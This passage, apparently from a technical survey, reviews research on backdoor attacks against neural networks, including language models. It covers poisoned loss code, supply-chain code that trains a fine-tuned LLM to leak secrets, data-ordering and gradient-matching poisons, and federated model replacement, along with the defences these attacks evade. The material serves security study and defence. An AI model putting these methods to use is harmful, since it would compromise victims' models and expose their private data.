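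For their closest comparison with trigger-only poisoning, they used the same task, replaced a fixed share of each batch with triggered images, and trained with the ordinary loss. MGDA did better than this method at every share they tried. They chose this task because they expected MGDA to help most with complex or multiple backdoors, so the result may not carry over to simpler ones. MGDA may have little room to improve on poisoning when a trigger only has to produce a single class, since Gu and colleagues' digit backdoors almost always worked after ordinary training on poisoned data. They made no such comparison on ImageNet, so those results show that compromised loss code can plant a backdoor at that scale, but not that it works better than adding the same triggered images to the dataset.

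The amount of triggered data also differs. A poisoned dataset might contain 1% or 5% triggered examples, while the basic blind attack adds a backdoor loss to every batch. Some of the attack's strength could come from training on more triggered examples rather than from how it chooses the loss weights.

### Extra computation and memory

The blind attack needs one more forward pass than an ordinary training step, for the triggered copies, and two more backward passes, to obtain the separate gradients for MGDA. The training program then backpropagates the combined loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give this count in their discussion of overhead, but elsewhere in the paper they count an extra forward and backward pass for each loss, which makes two of each. Sener and Koltun note that plain MGDA needs a backward pass for every task, which multiplies the training time by roughly the number of tasks.

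Memory use rises too, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of each forward pass. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured both increases for the film-review network on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. They show the results in a chart but give no percentages.

The code can save time by reusing the weights for several steps, or by attacking only near the end of training. One version cut the overhead significantly by attacking 10% of the batches and replacing half the reviews in each, so that triggered reviews made up 5% of the total. Clean accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. With so few triggered reviews, the attack resembles ordinary trigger-only poisoning, except that the triggered examples exist only while the program is running.

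A victim might notice the slowdown, but only if they knew how long training should take on the same hardware with the same settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried to hide the backdoor from several detection methods and proposed comparing the program's sequence of calculations with a trusted record.

### A replication on smaller datasets

Belluomini ran the released code on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The networks were much smaller than those in the ImageNet experiments, and training lasted 15 passes. Belluomini tested a single-pixel trigger and a pixel-pattern trigger on each dataset, with and without an extra loss term meant to defeat trigger inversion.

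Attack success rates in the eight runs ranged from 98.49% to 99.99%. Clean accuracy on the digits fell by at most 0.32 percentage points from 99.32%. Belluomini reports that clean accuracy on the clothing images fell by less than 1.5%, but it fell by 2.35 points, from 91.59% to 89.24%, in the run that combined the single-pixel trigger with the extra loss term. In the other three clothing runs, it fell by about 0.3 to 1.1 points.

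Belluomini also changed how the code assigned labels, so that the trigger worked only on images of one class. The attack success rate was still between 98.2% and 99.8%. These results confirm that the attack works on data its designers had not tried. But they rely on the original code and on easy image tasks, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the ImageNet or face-counting results are.

### Extra loss terms when the attacker controls the run

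An attacker who runs the whole training can inspect the network, adjust the loss and start again. Tan and Shokri (2019) gave their attacker this control in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. They started with ordinary poisoning, adding a white square to 5% of the training images and relabeling them as the target class. They then changed the loss so that clean and triggered images would produce similar internal representations in the network.

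To do this, they trained a second, smaller network called a discriminator. It looked at the activity in one of the classifier's hidden layers and tried to tell whether the input contained the trigger. If L is the ordinary classification loss and L_D is the discriminator's loss, the classifier minimised

L − λL_D

Because of the minus sign, the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator does badly. The two networks train against each other, and if the attack succeeds, the hidden activity for triggered images becomes similar to the activity for clean images. Many defences depend on a difference between the two. On CIFAR-10, a defence that removes unusual training examples and retrains the network cut the success rate of ordinary poisoning to 1.5%, but the rate was 97.3% when the attack included the additional loss term.

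The constant λ has the same role as the weights in the blind attack, but Tan and Shokri used a different value, from 10 to 50, for each combination of network and dataset. They also trained one combination for 1,000 passes through the data and the others for 30. A blind attacker could not have made these adjustments. Another version of the attack required more access, because Tan and Shokri had to examine a finished backdoored network before they could set up the loss for its replacement.

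These additional terms also differ more from data poisoning than L_backdoor does. L_backdoor is the usual loss on examples that someone could have put in the dataset. L_D measures whether hidden activity reveals the trigger, which the usual loss ignores, so adding triggered images to the dataset would not by itself add this term to the training. A data attacker would have to find examples whose ordinary gradients had a similar effect, which may be difficult or impossible for the reasons given in the previous section.

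Li, Ma and colleagues describe an attack by Salem and colleagues in which the attacker trains a second network, a trigger generator, together with the classifier. The generator learns to make effective triggers with different patterns and positions, while the classifier learns to respond to them. A blind attacker would have difficulty using this method, because the attacker needs the trained generator afterwards.

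### Adding to the gradient directly

In the attacks described so far, the malicious code changes the loss, which in turn changes the gradient. An attacker can also change the gradient without changing the reported loss. Such experiments seem to be rare outside distributed training, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*.

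The victim downloads an open language model together with the code that defines its architecture, then fine-tunes it on private documents. The attacker wrote that code but has no other access to the victim's machines. During training, the code searches the documents for secrets, such as passwords for online services, and trains the model to reveal each one in response to a particular query. These queries are the triggers, and the attacker can send them once the victim makes the model available to users.

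The update becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇L_main + g_attack)

where g_attack is the gradient that teaches the model the secrets. The program still reports L_main as the loss at each step, so the attack adds nothing to the number in the training log. It can affect later values indirectly, because the extra gradient moves the parameters to different places. In the experiments, the reported loss nevertheless stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

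Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter language model, using artificial secrets that made up about 0.37% of the training text. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character was correct. The attack recovered 98.38% of the secrets in a programming task, 100% in medical question answering and 99.08% in email summarisation. Task scores were 1.0% to 2.9% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training took 13.8% longer and used 0.55% more memory.

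The gradients conflicted here too. When the added gradient was applied to every trainable layer, the model memorised all the secrets but did worse at medical questions. Applying it only to the last part of the network gave better medical performance, but the attack then recovered no secrets. The attack also became less effective when there were more secrets. With secrets at 0.68% of the text, it recovered 66.92% of them from the three-billion-parameter model and 84.79% from an eight-billion-parameter one.

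The malicious code computes the added gradient with a standard loss on pairs of queries and answers, so anyone who had those pairs could produce a similar gradient by putting them in the training data. But the attacker does not know the secrets beforehand and could not have written the pairs. The code can build them from private data while the victim's program is running, which someone who only contributes examples to a dataset cannot do.

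## Experiments that steer the gradient through the choice of data

An attacker can also steer the gradient by choosing the training examples, without changing the loss or the gradient code. Every update then uses a correct gradient of the ordinary loss, but the chosen examples make it point in a direction that helps the attacker. The attacker can control which examples go into each batch during training, or alter a small number of examples beforehand.

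### Why the order of the batches matters

Training programs normally shuffle the data and draw batches at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) let an attacker make this choice instead. Batch order affects the result because each step changes the parameters at which the program computes the next gradient.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting parameters θ. Let H₂ be the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg₁, which changes the second gradient by about −ηH₂g₁. After both steps,

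θ_new ≈ θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term would be η²H₁g₂. For one pass through N batches, Shumailov and colleagues give the general form

θ_new ≈ θ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier.

For example, take a single parameter that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two batches with losses ½(θ − 1)² and (3/2)(θ + 1)². Their gradients at 0 are −1 and 3. Training on them in this order ends at −0.23, and training in the reverse order ends at −0.17. Using only the sum of the gradients at 0 would give −0.2 in both cases. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that such differences do not affect the final solution when the loss is convex, but can lead a deep network to a different solution.

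An attacker can lower a network's accuracy just by changing the order of its training data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept the same CIFAR-10 batches throughout training and presented them in an order based on their losses, the best test accuracy fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points. When the program formed new batches for every pass, the same attack lowered it by at most 1.6 points. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes a related test on MNIST, in which a short, maliciously ordered sequence of examples lowered accuracy modestly but the network continued to learn. These attacks lower accuracy but do not plant a backdoor.

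### Imitating a triggered batch with ordinary images

In the backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the sampler replaced whole batches, so some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all. The attack therefore did more than reorder the data, although they often describe it that way. Replacing batches changes the first sum in the formula as well as the second.

The sampler begins by adding the trigger to some training images, giving them the attacker's label and computing the gradient ĝ that they would produce. It never passes these images to the victim. Instead, it draws 300 random batches of ordinary, correctly labelled images, computes the gradient g of each, and passes on the batch with the smallest value of

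‖ĝ − g‖²

The victim's program then updates the model roughly as it would have on the triggered images. Shumailov and colleagues filled up to 30% of a batch with ordinary data and chose the rest to match the gradient of the triggered images, because batches of only chosen images conflicted more with normal learning.

They also estimated how many batches the sampler has to try. If a random batch has probability q of being close enough, the probability that n batches all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. To keep this down to p, the sampler needs

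n = ln p / ln(1 − q)

With q = 1% and p = 5%, this comes to 298 batches, almost exactly the number they used. But q becomes extremely small in a large network, because millions of components would have to match at once. Some gradients are also impossible to match. For example, if the second component of every natural gradient is twice the first, no choice of images will produce (1, 1).

Shumailov and colleagues therefore assume that natural gradients vary in every direction. A fixed set of 50,000 images cannot satisfy this assumption for a network with millions of parameters, because 50,000 gradients span at most 50,000 dimensions. The attack has to use approximate matches, which can be good enough because a small step lowers the backdoor loss whenever g and ĝ have a positive dot product.

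### How well the ordering backdoor worked

Shumailov and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested two large triggers, each affecting 30% of the image. One was a flag-like pattern over the whole image and the other was a set of nine white lines. The white-box attacker could compute gradients on the victim's network, while the black-box attacker used a surrogate, a different network trained alongside the victim's on the same batches.

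The table gives trigger accuracy, the attack success rate over the whole test set, as a percentage. An ordinary network therefore scores about 10%.

| Training data and attacker | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no attack | 11 ± 2 | 10 ± 1 | 10 ± 2 |
| Triggered images with changed labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Ordinary images, flag, white-box | 91 ± 13 | 77 ± 17 | 69 ± 21 |
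| Ordinary images, flag, black-box | 56 ± 20 | 49 ± 23 | 68 ± 19 |
| Ordinary images, white lines, white-box | 34 ± 7 | 25 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 |
| Ordinary images, white lines, black-box | 18 ± 4 | 17 ± 5 | 16 ± 4 |

The paper's main results are 99% with triggered data, 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box attacker. The last two figures come from the better trigger and each attacker's best batch size. With batches of 128, access to the victim's network made almost no difference, and with the white-line trigger, the black-box attack barely worked. In the 91% and 68% runs, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.6% without an attack to 78.5% for the white-box attacker and from 81.7% to 81.5% for the black-box attacker.

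The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes, so they measure how much the result depends on which class the attacker wants. No class can score above 100%, so a standard deviation of 13 points around an average of 91% means that at least one class scored below 80%. The black-box result of 68 ± 19 is consistent with some classes near 90% and others near 50%. An attacker who needs one particular class therefore could not rely on the average. Poisoning with triggered images had a standard deviation of less than half a point.

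Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a small network that sorts news articles by topic, using a string of 50 commas as the trigger. With batches of 32, trigger accuracy was 69 ± 24% for the white-box attacker and 58 ± 20% for the black-box attacker, compared with 16 ± 11% without an attack. With batches of 128, it was 5% or less for both attackers.

The amount of intervention the image attack needed is also unclear. The text describes up to 20 malicious batches in each of ten passes, followed by 80 more, but the caption to the results gives 10 batches and an appendix gives 90. Shumailov and colleagues add that three to five were enough for most models.

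### What control of sampling gives the attacker

The malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that draws the batches. In the black-box attack, the code handles the training examples, runs its own network on them and decides what the victim's network trains on next. This is a form of training access that a contributor to a dataset doesn't have. Shumailov and colleagues say that the black-box attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data, which is true at the start, before the code has handled any examples.

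Control of the batches also lets the attacker concentrate the malicious examples. A data poisoner normally cannot stop the training program from mixing poisoned examples with clean ones, which dilutes the poisoned examples' gradients. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) measured the effect of batch size on models that describe computer code. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% with single-example batches to under 5% with batches of 32. The models' descriptions also got worse as the batches grew, so weaker training overall may explain part of the fall.

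A replay check recomputes a recorded training step with independent code and compares the result with the recorded update. If the record contains the batches that the sampler supplied, the ordering attack passes this check, because the victim's code computed the update correctly from those batches. To detect the attack, the checker would also have to establish that the batches were sampled at random, and Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness came from.

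Someone could also falsify the training record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes a method that searches random batches for one that nearly reproduces a recorded update, then substitutes it for the real batch in the record. The search is much like that of Shumailov and colleagues, but it happens after training and changes the record instead of the network.

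### The gradient-matching objective

Gradient matching does not require the attacker to control the batches. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of Labradors to make a network classify a particular image of an otter as a Labrador. Their attack has no trigger, but it is the basis for an attack that uses one.

The attacker's problem has one optimisation inside another. Each change to the poisoned images leads to a different trained network, and the attacker wants the change whose network makes the desired mistake. Solving this directly would mean backpropagating through the victim's entire training. Geiping and colleagues instead take a network already trained on clean data, hold its parameters θ fixed, and compute two gradients:

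g_adv = ∇L(F_θ(x_t), y_adv)

g_poison = Σ ∇L(F_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

Here x_t is the otter and y_adv is the label "Labrador". The x_i are the Labrador photographs, the y_i are their correct labels, and the δ_i are the small changes to their pixels. The attacker adjusts these changes to minimise

B = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either gradient by a positive number does not change B, which is useful because gradient lengths vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the squared distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%, although squared distance worked better for very narrow networks.

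The attacker adjusts the images over 250 steps, repeats this from several random starting changes, and keeps the best set. At each step, the attacker randomly shifts, crops or flips the images, because many victims do this during training. When only the victim did this, the attack's success rate dropped to 32.5%.

Geiping and colleagues proved that a training step lowers the attacker's loss L_adv if the learning rate η is small enough compared with the alignment. If γ is the angle between the training gradient and ∇L_adv, and K limits how quickly ∇L_adv can change, it is sufficient that

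ηK < cos γ · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L_train‖

(The paper's proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but its proof has it as given here.) If the cosine also stays above some positive value, ∇L_adv shrinks to zero, so training reaches a point where the attacker's loss is flat, but not necessarily low. The proof does not establish that the gradients stay aligned, since the attacker aligned them for only one set of parameters. In an experiment, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was negative on clean data.

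With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, a common image network. On ImageNet, it succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 levels. When the same 1% of CIFAR-10 images had to target two chosen images at once, success fell to 65% for each, and with four it fell to 36% for each. This drop was a serious obstacle to building a backdoor, which has to work on any image that carries the trigger.

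### Backdoors whose trigger never appears in training

*Sleeper Agent* overcomes much of this difficulty by computing g_adv from many images instead of one chosen image. The attacker takes images from a source class, such as dogs, adds the trigger, labels them as the target class, such as cats, and averages their gradients. The attacker then alters ordinary cat photographs so that their gradient matches this average. Only these altered photographs go into the victim's dataset, with correct labels and no trigger, so the attack falls outside the definition of trigger-only poisoning.

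With the trigger at random positions, the basic objective alone achieved a success rate of only 34% on CIFAR-10. Choosing the cat photographs with the largest gradients raised the rate to 63%. Retraining the surrogate four times on the partly finished poison, to make it behave more like a network trained on poisoned data, raised it to 85%. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poison.

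These results are for ResNet-18, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels and an attacker who knew the architecture. The success rate was measured only on triggered images from the source class.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72% |
| 500 | 1% | 85% |

The last figure fell to 37% when the changes were limited to 8 levels, which makes them harder to see. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's compromised loss code reached 99% on ImageNet, but it used a different trigger and had access to every batch.

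Success rates varied widely between runs. With randomly generated triggers, the average was 82%, with a standard error of 5.8 points over 24 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between individual runs. Success exceeded 95% in most of the runs with four rounds of retraining, so a few poor runs pulled the average down. The choice of classes matters a great deal, partly because large objects in some classes dominate the image even when the trigger is present.

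### Transfer to unknown models

An attacker who supplies only data may have to guess the victim's architecture. The next table gives attack success rates for *Sleeper Agent* on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned.

| Surrogate used to make the poison | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNetV2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 85% | 73% | 75% |
| One ResNet-18 | – | 29% | 32% |
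| Several networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Several networks, including the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Using several surrogates recovered much of the success lost when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture, even without retraining the surrogates on the poison. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar pattern in attacks that targeted single chosen images. Under tighter limits on pixel changes, poison made on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against the same architecture and 8% against VGG11. A mixed group of six surrogates raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

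They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its architecture. The false label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but the top answer in only one. This test used a single chosen image and allowed changes of up to 32 levels, so it is weak evidence that a hidden-trigger backdoor would work against such a service.

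The victim's training routine can also differ from what the attacker planned for. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tested methods for choosing poisoned examples for fine-tuning language models. The attackers chose the examples assuming that every training step would use the whole dataset. When the victim doubled the amount of clean data, the attack failed completely under full-dataset training but partly survived training in batches of 32.

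### What the attacker needs instead of the gradients

All of these attacks influence the direction of the victim's gradients, but only the white-box sampler needs access to them. The others need computation, a good surrogate or control of the sampling. Shumailov and colleagues' sampler computes 300 trial gradients for every malicious batch. The CIFAR-10 attack in *Sleeper Agent* trains its surrogate for 40 passes through the data and then retrains it four times for 40 passes each, for a total of 200, compared with 80 for the victim.

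Making the poison takes much less compute when a suitable surrogate already exists. Geiping and colleagues used publicly available networks for their ImageNet attack and made the poison in under four hours of GPU time. They estimated that an earlier method, MetaPoison, would have needed over 500 days. The attacker also doesn't need the victim's exact dataset. In a test with five runs, the surrogate and the victim each trained on a different random half of ImageNet, and the attack succeeded in 80% of cases.

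Language models are harder to poison this way because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as one can with a pixel. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts probabilities over the possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each position and samples the poisoned text from them. The aim was to let dataset owners show that someone had trained a model on their text. The trigger is a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, and neither the prompt nor its secret response appears in the training data. The poisoned text only has to produce a gradient similar to the secret pair's.

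The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In one, poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens for a 360-million-parameter model. The secret responses then appeared among the model's 20 most likely next tokens so often that the probability of it happening by chance was about 10⁻¹⁴. This is strong evidence that the model had learned something about the secrets, but appearing in the top 20 is a much easier test than being the model's actual answer. Putting the secrets directly into the training data worked better.

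The method also assumed that the dataset owner knew the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Making the poison depended on surrogates trained on 20 billion tokens or more, at least twice as many as the 5 or 10 billion used to train the victims.

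## Experiments in distributed training, where participants send gradients

In federated learning, an attacker can alter an update without breaking into the server, because the server collects updates from participants without checking how they were computed. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) assume that the attacker controls one or a few participants, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker controls everything that happens on those phones, but not the other participants, how the server combines updates, or which rounds include the infected phones.

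This still requires more access than data poisoning. Someone can poison the data by typing misleading messages into an unmodified keyboard app, but has to modify the app to change the update. The difference in access is small for anyone who owns the device. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction between attackers who can only replace their local data and attackers who also control the local training.

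### Model replacement

In each round, the server sends the global model ρ to a group of participants. Each participant trains it on local data for several steps and sends back an update u_i, the difference between the resulting local model and ρ. An update is therefore the sum of several gradient steps. The server then computes

ρ_new = ρ + (1/k) Σ u_i

With 100 equally weighted participants, k is 100, so each participant moves the global model by only a hundredth of its own update. An attacker who has trained a backdoored model ρ* and sends the true difference, ρ* − ρ, will hardly change the global model. In model replacement, the attacker sends k(ρ* − ρ) instead. If a weight is 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.1, the attacker sends +10 for that weight instead of +0.1. After averaging,

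ρ_new = ρ* + (1/k) Σ_honest u_i

Late in training, the honest updates mostly cancel each other out, so the new global model is close to ρ*.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks, both with k = 100. The first was CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, where the triggers were natural features of photographs: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of striped walls. The attacker wanted the model to classify these cars as birds. The second was word prediction on Reddit posts, with about 83,000 users as participants. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker chose which word the model should predict next.

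A single malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training, although even one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted near the end of training lasted much longer than those planted early, when honest updates were still large.

The image results are based on very few pictures. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, for example, and the attacker trained on 27 of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. They also gave all the images with the trigger feature to the attacker, so no honest participant had correctly labelled examples that could undo the backdoor.

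### Comparison with participants who only poison data

In the same experiments, participants who only poisoned their data could not plant a backdoor in one round. Over 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, model replacement by 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning by 20%. With a BadNets-style pixel pattern, data poisoning left the success rate at the 10% expected without a backdoor, while model replacement planted the backdoor.

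For word prediction, model replacement reached an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the participants, or 8 out of about 80,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the number of data poisoners needed to match this at 400 (0.5% of the participants) in their introduction, but at 2.5%, which would be 2,000, in their results. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many attackers as model replacement.

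The equivalence theorem allows such a gap because it doesn't limit how much poison a data attacker may need. But much of the gap probably comes from the multiplication by 100. The data poisoners' updates had ordinary lengths, and the server averaged them with everyone else's, so the comparison mostly shows how much an attacker gains when the server accepts updates of any length.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than gradual poisoning, because it involves large modifications and assumes a stronger attacker. The paper considers gradual poisoning by several participants realistic because it needs no privileged access. According to the paper, a single participant must use more poisoned data, which is easier to detect, and the model may lose the backdoor between rounds.

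### Clipping and noise

Multiplying an update by 100 multiplies its length, or norm, by 100. A server that can see individual updates can easily measure the norm. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2.

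The server can reject long updates or clip them, which means shortening them to a maximum norm M without changing their direction. One participant can then move the global model by at most M/k in a round. With M = 3 and k = 30, the limit is 0.1, so a single attacker would need at least ten rounds to reach a backdoored model at a distance of 1, and the honest participants would be moving the global model in other directions during those rounds. Clipping prevents one participant from replacing the model in a single round, but a clipped update can still point in any direction, including directions that no local data would produce.

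The backdoor in this study made the classifier read 7s written by certain people as 1s. One attacker took part in every round and knew the server's limit on the size of updates. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a small amount of random noise to the clipped updates weakened the attack further, again with little loss of accuracy. The combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, a method for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model, but Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy protection requires.

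Sun and colleagues also found that attacks became less effective when the attacker controlled under 1% of users. In a system with ten million phones, 1% would be 100,000 phones, far more than the 8 participants the attacker controlled in the word-prediction experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, and these examples could repair the model.

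Clipping has done less well on text:

- *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that a limit of 10 left success rates of about 60% to 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Noise lowered the first two from 62% and 60% to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, a limit of 15 left a success rate of 43%, and noise reduced this to 35%.
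- Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack on word prediction still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Limits and noise levels strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.
- *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested an attack that affects only a model's representations of rare words. With the strictest limit that did not reduce clean accuracy, the final success rate was nearly the same as without clipping. Noise strong enough to interfere noticeably with the main task still left it at about 75%.

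Similar failures have occurred with images. In *FTA* (2023), clipping weakened older attacks on three image datasets but had less effect on the paper's own attack, which needs only a small update. A norm limit is therefore a good defense against crude model replacement, but an update of normal size may still contain a backdoor.

### Robust aggregation

A server can also replace the average with a rule that gives unusual updates less influence. One such rule, Krum, adds up the distances from each submitted model to its nearest neighbours and adopts the model with the smallest total. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. With 1,000 participants in a round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of supplying the chosen model, partly because honest participants' data differed so much that their models were widely scattered. The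 attacker also no longer had to scale up its model, since Krum adopts one model instead of averaging them.

Taking the median of each parameter protects against model replacement, because a single extreme value cannot move a median very far. But it discards much of what participants with unusual data contribute. Without any attack, median aggregation reduced the word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. This loss is substantial because the maximum accuracy on the task is about 20%, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

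Testing each submitted model on ordinary examples has a similar problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model with 91% accuracy and trained it for 100 more rounds. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 honest participants at least once submitted a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. A server that rejected every such model would lose a good deal of training data from honest participants.

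More recent defences combine several approaches. *DOPA* (2025), a study of attacks by a single participant, includes Flame, which groups similar updates, adjusts its clipping limit and adds noise. It also includes FedDF, in which the server trains a new model to imitate the participants' models on a public dataset instead of averaging their updates. This requires a suitable dataset. Nguyen and colleagues judge that most defences work only against known attacks and that an attacker who knows about these defences can get around them.

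### Secure aggregation

The server needs access to each participant's update to clip it or compare it with others. Many federated systems are designed to prevent this access because updates can reveal private training data. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, gives the server only the combined update, so the server cannot measure the norm of any one participant's update or identify who sent a malicious one.

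Secure aggregation also hides the traces of data poisoning. Even without it, the server could not run a replay check, because the training data never leaves the participants' devices.

Clipping can in principle work with secure aggregation if each participant attaches a range proof, a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that making such proofs efficient was an active research problem. The server can also try to repair the combined model after training, which it can do without seeing individual updates.

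### Gradient replacement in vertical federated learning

The systems described so far use horizontal federated learning, in which participants hold the same kind of data about different people, whereas participants in vertical federated learning hold different data about the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to model the financial risk of business customers. The participants are usually a few organisations, so an attacker would have to be one of them or take control of one, and could not just join with a phone.

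Only one organisation, the active party, has the labels. For each training example i, a passive party runs its own model on the features it holds and sends the output H_i to the active party. The active party combines the outputs from all parties, computes the loss and sends back ∂L/∂H_i, which shows how the loss changes with that output. The passive party uses the chain rule to obtain the gradient for its own parameters θ:

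∇L = (∂L/∂H_i)(∂H_i/∂θ)

A malicious passive party cannot plant a backdoor in the usual way, because it cannot change the labels and may not even know them. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that it needs to know only one example j from the target class. When it trains on a triggered example i, it uses the gradient that the active party returned for j:

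γ(∂L/∂H_j)(∂H_i/∂θ)

The factor γ controls the attack's strength. The passive party also sends a substitute for the triggered example's output, so it falsifies a message as well as a gradient.

Suppose there are three classes, the third is the target, and the network gives example j the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The returned gradient is then (0.3, 0.3, −0.6), and a step in the opposite direction raises the output for the third class and lowers the other two. When the passive party applies this gradient to triggered examples, its model learns to favor the third class for inputs that contain the trigger, whatever labels the active party has for those examples.

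The replaced gradient changes only the attacker's own model, which the active party never sees, so the active party has no incoming update to clip. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without revealing them, does not help either. In the encrypted system that Liu, Zou and colleagues studied, the attacker can swap one encrypted gradient for another without reading either. A third party decrypts the results, but each participant first adds a random mask to keep its gradient private from that third party, and the mask also hides the substitution.

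Liu, Zou and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags. For the first three, each party received half of every image, and about 1% of the training images carried a small pixel trigger. For NUS-WIDE, the trigger was a text feature that already occurred in under 1% of the examples. The attacker knew ten examples from the target class. They show the success rates in charts and state that some were above 90%. They used γ = 10 in most experiments because much larger values ruined performance on the main task.

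A later comparison was less favourable to gradient replacement. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the paper's own method, in which the passive party changes only its inputs, not the gradients. That party compares the gradients it receives to identify examples that probably belong to the target class, then alters those examples and adds the trigger. The table gives percentages for two-party training with 1% of the examples poisoned.

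| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, gradient replacement | Success, gradient replacement | Clean accuracy, changed inputs | Success, changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.96 | 77.08 | 44.07 | 80.69 | 94.98 |
| ImageNet | 79.63 | 73.01 | 19.21 | 79.47 | 93.15 |
| Breast tissue images | 91.90 | 88.45 | 98.93 | 89.52 | 99.11 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.62 | 81.99 | 51.98 | 85.01 | 98.97 |

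The 52% success rate on film reviews may be no better than chance. Xuan and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older attack was weak, but their explanation is plausible. They say gradient replacement depends heavily on which target example the attacker knows and ignores how the other party's features affect the final answer.

This is the opposite of the result for horizontal learning, where changing the update was far more effective than changing the data. A false gradient is powerful when it goes straight into a shared model, but here it trains only the attacker's part of the network. The party that changes its inputs still has more access than an ordinary data poisoner because it sees new gradients throughout training.

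### Defences in vertical federated learning

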